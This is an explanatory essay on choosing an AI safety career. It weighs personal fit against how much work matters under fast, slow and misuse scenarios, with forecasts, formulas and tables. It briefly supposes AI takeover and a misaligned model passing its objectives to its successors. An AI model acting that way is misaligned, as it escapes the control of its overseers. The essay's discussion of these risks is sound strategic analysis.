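# Choosing an AI safety career: personal fit and comparative advantage against scenario leverage

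## The choice and the terms it turns on

People take AI safety jobs to reduce the harm that advanced AI could do. Some of these jobs are technical, such as alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of the other work needs no technical research. Governments need people who can write and enforce rules for AI companies, the companies need people who can keep attackers out of their systems, and every organisation in the field needs managers and writers. The value of each job depends on how fast AI advances and which danger proves the worst, and nobody choosing among the jobs knows either.

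Suppose a technology lawyer with fifteen years of experience wants to work on AI safety. She advises companies on AI regulation, knows how regulators think, and could probably move to a public agency or a policy institute within months. She could also leave the law and retrain for a couple of years in alignment research, where she would start near the bottom. One adviser tells her to work where an extra person matters most. He thinks that is in preparing for a future in which AI advances very fast and humans lose control of it, because so few people are ready for that, so he recommends alignment research. Another adviser tells her to work where she is unusually good, which is the law.

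The two advisers are estimating different quantities, and she needs both of them, along with a few that neither has mentioned.

### Three scenarios and their overlaps

A scenario here is a description of how AI development could go, specific enough for the lawyer to judge which work would help in that scenario. Most of the dispute is about three of them.

In the *fast misalignment scenario*, AI systems take over AI research within a few years, and the main danger is that humans fail to control them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one version in its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). In that version, one of today's leading American companies is the first to reach full automation, by the end of 2027, when governments have barely adopted AI and no binding international agreement exists.

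In the *slow scenario*, transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) takes a decade or more to arrive, so institutions have time to respond. In Forethought's 2045 version, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been used throughout the economy.

In the *misuse-dominated scenario*, the main harm comes from people who use AI for attacks, fraud, weapons or seizing power.

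The fast and slow scenarios are separated by date, but the misuse scenario has no date, so the scenarios overlap. Misuse can happen in a fast world. One of Forethought's two authors guesses that if the United States dominates AI, the risk of a coup there is about 22% if automation comes by 2027, and 7% if it comes by 2045. If these rough guesses are right, one of the worst kinds of misuse is mostly a fast-world problem. The risk from weapons may instead be higher in a slow world, since a longer wait gives more people access to the capabilities needed to build a pathogen. Misalignment can also appear slowly. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects AI to speed up its own development gradually, but still worries that a misaligned model could help design its successor and pass on its objectives, leaving a whole line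 of later models misaligned.

If the lawyer writes a probability beside each label, she must count a slow world full of AI-assisted crime only once, even though it fits two of the labels. A world in which AI takes over AI research in six years fits neither "a few years" nor "a decade or more". She can give such worlds their own line or use her judgment to divide their probability between those two labels, but she shouldn't leave them out of the total.

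People also confuse *timelines* with *takeoff* speed. Timelines concern how long AI takes to reach some threshold, such as doing all of AI research. Takeoff concerns how long it then takes to get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In a 2014 forum post, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. Forethought expects short timelines and fast takeoff to go together, partly because software improvements feed back on themselves faster than improvements in chip production do, and AI will probably automate the software work earlier. Takeoff could still come late and be fast, in which case the lawyer would have many years to prepare for a very short crisis.

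### Probability, leverage, marginal value, fit and carry-over

*Probability* is how likely a scenario is, given the evidence a person has. Informed people's estimates differ widely. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. According to Wiblin, Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. Clark and Ord are forecasting different events, which explains some of the gap but surely not all of it.

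*Leverage* is the expected good an extra unit of work does if a given scenario is true, before weighting by that scenario's probability. Suppose a year of alignment research would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 0.02 percentage points in a fast world and by 0.01 in a slow world. Other things equal, its leverage is twice as high in the fast world.

Other things may well not be equal, and Forethought shows why by defining leverage separately for two kinds of work. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less if a coup would probably ruin the future anyway. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as making coups harder, leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance that the world avoids takeover. The lawyer therefore has to consider both how much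 progress she could make on her own problem and how likely other people are to solve the rest.

*Marginal value* is what one more person adds, given those already at work. The first lawyer at a new AI regulator may determine whether its rules survive in court, while the fortieth mostly reduces the backlog. Leverage is also marginal. It depends on what one more person adds within a given scenario, so it falls as more people join the field. An adviser who argues only that alignment research as a whole is important hasn't shown how much the next researcher would add.

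80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines *personal fit* as a person's long-run productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the others likely to take it. If the lawyer would produce twice as much useful regulatory work as the typical entrant but a fifth as much useful alignment research, her fit is 2 for the regulatory job and 0.2 for the research job. 80,000 Hours then multiplies the average impact of a job by a person's fit for it to get her total impact. To multiply leverage by fit in the same way, the lawyer has to estimate leverage for a typical entrant. If she bases that estimate on how she would struggle in her own first year at a laboratory, she will count her poor fit twice.

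*Carry-over* is the share of a job's value that survives if a scenario other than the intended one comes true. A plan for the safety team of one present-day company may be worth almost nothing in 2045, but a researcher whom the lawyer trains for 2028 can still be useful then. Forethought similarly argues that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. In the 2021 forum thread *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, one commenter called present alignment research a top priority in both fast and slow worlds, and noted that alignment research was his own job. Work planned for long timelines often carries over poorly to short ones, because a ten-year project that AI overtakes in its third year may have produced nothing yet.

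The five terms fit together in one line. For a job aimed at a particular scenario,

$$\text{value} = f \times L \times \Big(p + \sum_i c_i\, q_i\Big)$$

where *f* is the person's fit, *L* the job's leverage in the scenario it is aimed at, *p* the probability of that scenario, *qᵢ* the probability of each other scenario and *cᵢ* the carry-over to it. Marginal value has no symbol of its own because it is already inside *L*.

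### Why neither probability nor leverage is enough

Extra help may be unnecessary in the most likely world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread through society and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Forethought likewise thinks that on longer timelines the world is more likely to deal with takeover risk "without our involvement". If that is right, the lawyer could be 70% confident of a slow world and still do little good by preparing for it. But this argument covers only takeover risk. For work on other problems, such as coups and public reasoning, Forethought tentatively finds that long timelines offer the most leverage.

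Choosing by leverage alone fails in the opposite way. A scenario with a 2% probability needs fifty times the leverage of a certain one to matter as much in expectation. The person may also be of little use in the scenario she picks, which is the harder problem for a mid-career lawyer. The fast scenario that makes alignment research look most valuable also leaves her the least time to become good at it, and fit is defined in terms of long-run productivity. If machines take over AI research in 2028, two years of retraining would use up most of the time in which her research could matter.

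An invented example shows how much this can change. It has two possible futures, a fast misalignment world with a 30% probability and a slow world with a 70% probability. The units of leverage are arbitrary.

| | Alignment research, aimed at the fast world | AI regulation, aimed at the slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the intended scenario | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Leverage in that scenario | 5 | 1 |
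| Carry-over to the other scenario | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value for a typical entrant | 2.55 | 0.76 |
| The lawyer's fit | 0.2 | 2 |
| Value for the lawyer | 0.51 | 1.52 |

Everybody would choose regulation if they considered only probability, and alignment research if they considered only leverage. With all the terms included, a typical entrant does over three times as much good in alignment research as in regulation, while the lawyer does about three times as much in regulation. Her result depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of her fit for alignment research. If that were 0.6 instead of 0.2, she would do equal good in either job.

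The table also pairs each job with a scenario, as her first adviser did, but she can choose the two separately. Forethought's list of people who should probably focus on short timelines includes well-informed policymakers who can start at once, as well as researchers. She could agree with her first adviser about the scenario, stay a lawyer, and work on rules that would bind AI companies by next year. The table needs a separate column for this third option.

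The formula also leaves out any effect a choice has on the probabilities themselves. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it reasonable for someone doing technical safety research to assume a fast takeoff, since early work matters most in that scenario. They called the same assumption a mistake for anyone choosing strategic direction, because such choices may change how likely a fast takeoff is. Regulation that slows a race between companies may also change the probabilities, so the lawyer should count that change as well as the good the regulation does within each scenario.

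### Where the two pieces of advice come from

The emphasis on fit comes chiefly from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its name refers to the hours in a 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. Its advice on fit developed around careers of that length and many problems, from global health to pandemics. It has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on AI, saying that companies could plausibly build AGI (AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) within a decade.

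Arguments about timing and leverage developed on research blogs and forums. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. He argued that distant threats are hard to see clearly, so specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that builds a movement or corrects its course benefits from an early start. A survey of experts at the time gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of human-level AI, and Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building towards specialist technical work. In a post a month later, he and Cotton-Barratt told safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued more generally that, all else being equal,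 people should prefer to work on risks that might come early.

The two camps overlap. Will MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and co-wrote Forethought's note. Ord helped make the early case for concentrating on fast takeoffs. But he told Wiblin in 2026 that although work on short timelines has real advantages, he rejects it as blanket advice and would rather individuals specialise so that somebody covers each plausible period.

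### The order of the estimates

It helps to start with specific jobs rather than fields, because one can estimate the leverage of a post drafting incident-reporting rules but not of "AI policy". For each job, the lawyer then writes down the probabilities of the scenarios, the leverage for a typical entrant and the carry-over, and only then her own fit. 80,000 Hours recommends much the same order, in which people first find some high-impact paths and then choose among them by fit. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, a 2024 forum post, insists on this order. The best reason for it is probably that a lawyer who starts from her talent for regulation will be tempted to conclude that regulators will matter.

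Nick Laing, a commenter on that post, replied that the sequence is very hard to follow for someone who has given most of their adult life to one cause, as many mid-career professionals have. He would first encourage such a person to do more good on their current path. This is a fair objection to asking the lawyer to start from scratch, but she can still write down the leverage of her present path before her fit for it.

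Comparative advantage depends on what everyone else could do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Personal fit* points out that when people can coordinate, someone may do more for the group by taking a job that fits them less well.

The lawyer need not spend her time on the estimates in order. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* reports that once people have narrowed their options to jobs that address pressing problems, the questions that matter most are often mundane, such as whether they would get the job if they applied. She can find that out in a few weeks by applying, while another few weeks of reading about timelines would probably not change her probabilities much.

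## Weighting scenarios by probability and leverage

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument supports the adviser who wants the lawyer to prepare for a fast and dangerous future. In March 2026, Greenblatt replied to *Broad Timelines*, an essay in which Ord argued that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI. Greenblatt accepted that the date is very uncertain, but concluded that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines, because work aimed at them has more leverage and usually keeps much of its value if AI takes longer.

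### The case for short timelines

One of Greenblatt's reasons is that so few people work on the problem now. Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, adds that if AI takes longer, many people, probably including world leaders, will turn to the problem, and projects already under way will have more time to produce results.

Greenblatt also thinks that work for short timelines is easier to target. If AI takes over AI research by 2028, the companies, techniques and politicians involved will mostly be today's. Researchers can test safety methods on models that resemble the dangerous ones, and lawyers can write rules for companies that already exist. Anyone preparing for 2040 has to guess what the models will be like and which companies and politicians will be involved.

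People also think more concretely about the near future. The economist Robin Hanson calls this "near mode", as opposed to the abstract and often idealised way people think about distant events. Greenblatt expects near mode to bring several benefits, mostly by reducing bias. He gives no evidence for this, and some of the benefit is probably the ease of aiming already described, so near mode shouldn't add much to anybody's estimate.

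His argument from risk is more interesting. He thinks that short timelines are more dangerous, and that most work does more good in more dangerous worlds. In a simple model this is true only up to a point. Suppose a year of work lowers the log-odds of a catastrophe by a small fixed amount *k*, whatever the starting risk *r*. The probability of catastrophe then falls by about

$$k\,r(1-r)$$

which is largest when the risk is 50%. If the risk is 5% in a slow world and 30% in a fast one, the same work does over four times as much good in the fast world. If the risk is 50% in the slow world and 90% in the fast one, the work does little more than a third as much good in the fast world. Greenblatt acknowledges that this argument depends on his views about the size of the risk and about which work helps most.

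The argument also doesn't favour alignment research in particular. The less time there is, the less likely alignment researchers are to finish, and the better slowing AI development looks.

His last argument is that work for short timelines should transfer fairly well to long ones in most areas, with less transfer in the other direction. Multiplier makes the same point about research, because someone who does research for long timelines has to speculate about how people will build transformative AI in a world that may look little like the present. But work for short timelines can also do harm if timelines turn out to be long. Ord warns that people who predict an early transformation may lose credibility when it doesn't come, and that people who compromise their values to please today's companies and governments may later find somebody else in charge. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually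 small, though he wouldn't ignore them.

High leverage isn't enough if short timelines are very unlikely. Greenblatt puts about a 25% probability on full automation of AI research and development (R&D) within two and a half years and 50% within five, or by September 2028 and March 2031, counting from March 2026.

These figures determine how much leverage fast-scenario work must have to be the better choice. If nothing carries over between the scenarios, a typical entrant does more good by working on the fast scenario when the ratio of its leverage to that of slow-scenario work exceeds the odds against the fast scenario. At a probability of 25%, those odds are three to one, so fast-scenario work must have more than three times the leverage. At 50%, any advantage is enough. If Greenblatt is right about carry-over, the required ratio is lower.

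The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that perhaps a large share of effort should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, and that this work may have more leverage on long timelines, as Forethought tentatively finds. He currently rejects both claims but says he is very uncertain.

### What forecasters expect

Greenblatt's probabilities may already be out of date. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

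Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report. Their group had published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

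These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had decided in August to forecast on a similar condition, that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before the lawyer uses such a number in her calculation, she has to lower it to reflect her estimate of the chance that companies or governments slow development, and her own work might change that chance.

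The forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Under his version of the group's model at the time, there was less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures implied three months later. Lifland and colleagues have several hypotheses about why the model failed, but no firm conclusion. The surprise is evidence for faster progress, but also a reason to trust the model less.

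The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these forecasts are much too fast. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff actually give to AI. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

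A gap in task length closes quickly if growth is exponential, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But AI that can finish only short tasks on its own might still speed up research a great deal when people supervise it, and METR's estimate is of research speed. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

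The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel includes AI experts as well as superforecasters, who are people with strong records in predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

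| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
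| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |

The rows describe different events, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. A company could automate its AI research years before anyone sells a system that beats good professionals at nearly every desk job, and a panel might take even longer to agree that this had happened. But the panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the experts' medians gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so they surely expect slower progress than Lifland does.

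Past accuracy hasn't settled the matter. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as the others did. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how well those scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Some evidence suggests that the institute's panel was too cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models before the survey had closed.

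The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between these groups. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He rejects any plan that needs more time than this, and any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Few single jobs meet both conditions, but a person may meet them by taking a job that is useful immediately and continuing a longer project alongside it.

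### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord advises against picking a side on AI timelines. Informed people disagree so much, he argues, that it would be unreasonable to expect transformative AI within a narrow range of years. His best example is Kokotajlo, whom most people know as an advocate of short timelines. As of early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

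Ord divided the same distribution by US presidential term, with 28% falling in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier, which must raise the current term's share, but planning for only one period would still be a mistake.

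Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more work into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Greenblatt also favours extra weight on short timelines, but he and Ord disagree about how much.

They also draw different lessons from the same observation about the distant future. Ord writes that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and AI may have pushed unemployment into double figures. Greenblatt thinks this makes long timelines hard to prepare for. Ord concludes that people should rely less on plans tailored to today's world and more on projects whose value grows over time, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD, training students or making a major career change. The lawyer's retraining would belong on this list.

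Ord's evidence for such projects is mostly personal. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. Both are impressive successes that Ord remembers well, but he doesn't count the projects that failed.

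Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and find readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if transformative AI would make the book worthless, its expected value is still about 80% of what it would be without that risk.

That calculation treats early and late worlds as equally important. If early worlds have more leverage, the book keeps its 80%, but a project that pays off at once becomes more valuable by comparison. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the book has its effect, and *m* the leverage of early worlds relative to late ones. The book does more good than the immediate project if it is better, in the worlds where both have time to work, by a factor of more than

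$$1+\frac{mp}{1-p}$$

| Chance that AI arrives first | Factor needed if leverage is equal | Factor needed if early leverage is three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 | 4 |

The requirement in the lower row is probably too strict for the book, because Greenblatt was forecasting the automation of AI research, and a book could still influence decisions after that.

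Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. An option three times better than the next would pass in every cell of the table except the last, while one only 30% better would pass in just the first. So whether a person should take Ord's advice depends less on the exact timeline than on how much better her long project is than her immediate alternatives. She may be able to find that out even if she doesn't work in AI forecasting.

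### Decision importance, adjusted for leverage

Forecasts of when AI will reach some ability can mislead career planning, because important decisions come both before and after that date. Multiplier proposes forecasting *decision importance* instead, meaning how much of AI's long-run effect the decisions made in a given period will settle. Some of these decisions are about how to avoid human extinction, either from AI systems that dominate humans or from new weapons. If people survive, they will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities.

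Multiplier takes its figures from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed something like 15% of decision importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This distribution is noticeably later than his automation forecast. He gives a 50% chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by March 2031, but places 60% of decision importance after 2032.

The post then multiplies each period's probability by a leverage weight, which is 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 after that. The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each one by that total turns them back into shares.

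| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The multiplier alone moves the period before 2029 from least important to most important. Its numbers are weak, because they come from the median answers to an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question. *Multiplier* says that they may be totally wrong, and finds the arguments for higher and lower ratios about equally good.

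If the years before 2029 have high decision importance because they are dangerous, raising their leverage for the same reason counts the danger twice. The post avoids this by defending its multipliers only with neglectedness and ease of targeting, leaving out Greenblatt's argument from risk. Anyone who chooses their own multipliers should do the same.

### A master's degree as a test

Multiplier applies the method to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. She would study from January 2027 to December 2028. From 2029 to 2036 the degree would make her 40% more productive than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job, and after 2036 it would make no difference. Her productivity is otherwise assumed to stay constant.

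If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, she would get the same amount done with or without the degree. Without it, she would have seven years of ordinary work. With it, she would have five years at 1.4 times the productivity, which also comes to seven. When the single date is replaced with a probability distribution, getting the degree is barely better.

The degree does slightly better if we weight by decision importance. The comparison leaves out the years after 2036 because they are the same either way.

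| | Job at once | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 |
| Total with equal leverage | 60 | 63 |
| Total with a multiplier of 3 before 2029 | 90 | 63 |

With the leverage multiplier, the degree loses clearly. In general, study is worthwhile if

$$g \times A > m \times B$$

where *g* is the gain in productivity, *A* the decision importance of the years in which she enjoys it, *B* the decision importance of the years she spends studying, and *m* the leverage of those years relative to the later ones. Here *g* × *A* is 0.4 × 45, or 18, and *B* is 15. The degree therefore loses once *m* exceeds 1.2. At a multiplier of 3 it would have to raise her productivity by 100%, so that she did twice as much useful work each year as she would have done without it.

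The result doesn't depend much on the survey. If the true multiplier were half as large, at 1.5, the degree would still be the worse choice. The degree comes out ahead only if the years before 2029 have almost no extra leverage.

Some of the other inputs matter more. The 40% gain is only an assumption, and it should be measured against how productive the person would be after two years in the job, since people usually learn something in that time. If the 40% leaves this learning out, two years of experience that raised her later productivity by 7% would cancel the degree's advantage even with equal leverage.

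The length of study matters most. Suppose a one-year degree brought the same 40% gain, and decisions in 2027 and 2028 were equally important. She would miss only 2027 and work at the higher level in 2028. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would then come out ahead, 94.5 to 90. A part-time degree could do even better if she could keep her job.

More recent forecasts count against the two-year degree. The 15% figure matches Greenblatt's forecasts from March, before METR's report. Moving three percentage points of decision importance from after 2036 to before 2029 would make the degree only tie, even with equal leverage. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would win only if less than 6% of decision importance fell before 2029.

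The lawyer can assess retraining the same way. If she leaves legal work for two years to learn alignment research and the multiplier is 3, her research from 2029 must do at least twice as much good each year as her legal work would have done. She gives up more than the student, who loses only two years in an entry-level job.

All these results treat work as useful only in the period when someone does it. A rule that the lawyer drafts in 2028 might bind companies in 2034, which would favour starting now. Knowledge and contacts from a degree might still help her after 2036, which would favour study. Also, if she compares many rough estimates of leverage and picks the highest, it will probably be too high, because overestimates are more likely to rank first.

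### What timeline arguments imply for misuse

The lawyer may be more worried about people who misuse AI than about AI that escapes human control, but she can't use the estimates above to choose which to work on. Greenblatt, Ord and Multiplier all compare earlier dates with later ones. The multiplier of 3 applies to everything before 2029, so it gives her no reason to count misalignment three times as heavily as misuse in 2028.

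Forethought's separate estimates for takeover and for other work are the closest thing to a comparison of threats, but they mainly concern how each kind of leverage changes with the date. The lawyer needs to know whether one more person in 2028 would do more good against engineered pandemics or against misaligned AI, and the estimates don't show that.

Some of Greenblatt's arguments do apply to misuse. Today's models and criminals are easier to study than those of 2040, so work against misuse is also easier to aim at the near future. Concreteness may help even more here, because people already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and defenders can learn from these cases.

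Some kinds of misuse are more neglected than others. Banks lose money to fraud, so they have reason to spend on preventing it whether or not the lawyer helps. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to prevent a coup. The lawyer should therefore estimate how neglected each threat is, rather than use a single figure for "misuse".

The argument from risk applies least reliably to misuse. Coups may be likelier if AI comes early, but Forethought tentatively finds more leverage against them if AI comes late. The danger from weapons may grow with time. A multiplier for early work on AI takeover could therefore be wrong for either kind of misuse, and might even adjust in the wrong direction.

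Decision importance measures AI's effect on the long run. A pandemic or a coup could change the long run, but ordinary fraud probably won't, however many people it hurts. If the lawyer cares about those victims for their own sake, she also needs to count the harm she could prevent each year, whether or not it has later effects.

She can still use the timeline arguments to choose between projects against the same threat. Suppose one project would improve DNA order screening by 2028 and another by 2034. If she thinks early work on this problem has three times the leverage, the later project has to achieve more than three times as much per unit of decision importance to be the better choice. To choose between DNA screening and AI control, she would have to compare what one more person adds to each over the same years.

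## How leverage varies with role, resources and career stage

Multiplier gives work done before 2029 a weight of 3, whoever does it. But a sixteen-year-old can do very little about AI by then, while a civil servant who is drafting AI rules this year may be doing the most important work of her career. Even if the two agreed on every forecast, they could be right to prepare for different futures. An adviser who knows only the scenario can't tell someone how much leverage they would have in it.

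A person's career stage determines which jobs they can get and when they can start. If their list of possible jobs already reflects their seniority, they shouldn't count it again when judging their fit.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Forethought's note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill can be used to separate what depends on the scenario from what depends on the person. It divides leverage into *takeover impact*, which comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better if no takeover happens. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, sets the value of the future after a takeover at 0 and that of the best achievable future at 1.

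Let *s₀* be the chance of avoiding a takeover if the lawyer does nothing, and *v₀* the value of a future without one. Let *s₁* and *v₁* be the same quantities once she has made the best use of her resources. Her total impact is then

$$(s_1-s_0)\,v_0 \;+\; s_1\,(v_1-v_0)$$

The first term is her takeover impact, and the second is her trajectory impact. The differences in brackets depend on what she can do, while the quantities outside depend almost entirely on the scenario, because one person barely changes *s₁*.

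Suppose the world has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, and a future without one would be worth 0.25. An alignment researcher who raises the 80% to 80.01% adds 0.000025. A lawyer who makes coups harder, and so raises the 0.25 to 0.2501, adds 0.00008, over three times as much. Improving a takeover-free future adds more in this example than making it slightly more likely, because such a future is already likely but not very good. However, the two improvements may not be equally hard to achieve, and coups may well be harder to influence.

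### What the future is worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *v₀*, which they treated as the chance of a nearly ideal future, for three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and on the rows above it. The table gives Forethought's figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order.

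| | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

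Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would reach the right ones through careful reflection. The last row covers people who fix their values too early or pick up bad ones from persuasive ideas, and groups that fail to make mutually beneficial deals.

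Taylor and MacAskill both rate the value of the future highest in the 2035 scenario, at 1.29 and 1.54 times its value in the 2027 scenario, respectively. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could cut it there by more than 1.29 points, on Taylor's figures, or 1.54, on MacAskill's. These thresholds treat the two scenarios as equally likely, and they double if she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027.

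The future is also worth more in 2035 than in 2045, by a factor of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's factor should probably be 1.75, because her four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14.

Taylor's reasoning about power explains why the middle date does well. In her 2027 scenario, the United States has an 85% chance of dominating the world through AI, and most of the danger comes from a coup there. By 2045, the US chance of dominance has fallen to 35%, while China's has risen from 10% to 50%. She thinks Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. Until about 2035, the danger of a US coup falls faster than the danger from China grows. After that, the danger from China grows faster than the danger of a US coup falls.

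But that row accounts for little of the difference between 2027 and 2035, raising the value of the future by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. Most of the increase comes from the two rows below the catastrophes, which are the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining. Some of the increase in the values row also comes from how power is distributed, because a future run by a hundred people could pass the first test and still go badly.

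Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in the ranking either. They initially expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, and changed their minds partly because they hadn't appreciated how much China's chances would grow. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily put short timelines first. They mainly want readers to keep the idea of taking the value of the future into account.

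The lawyer can therefore treat 1.29 and 1.54 as signs that the value of the future probably differs by less than a factor of two between 2027 and 2035. Her ability to reduce the risk may differ by much more.

### Researchers, funders and people who work on the quality of the future

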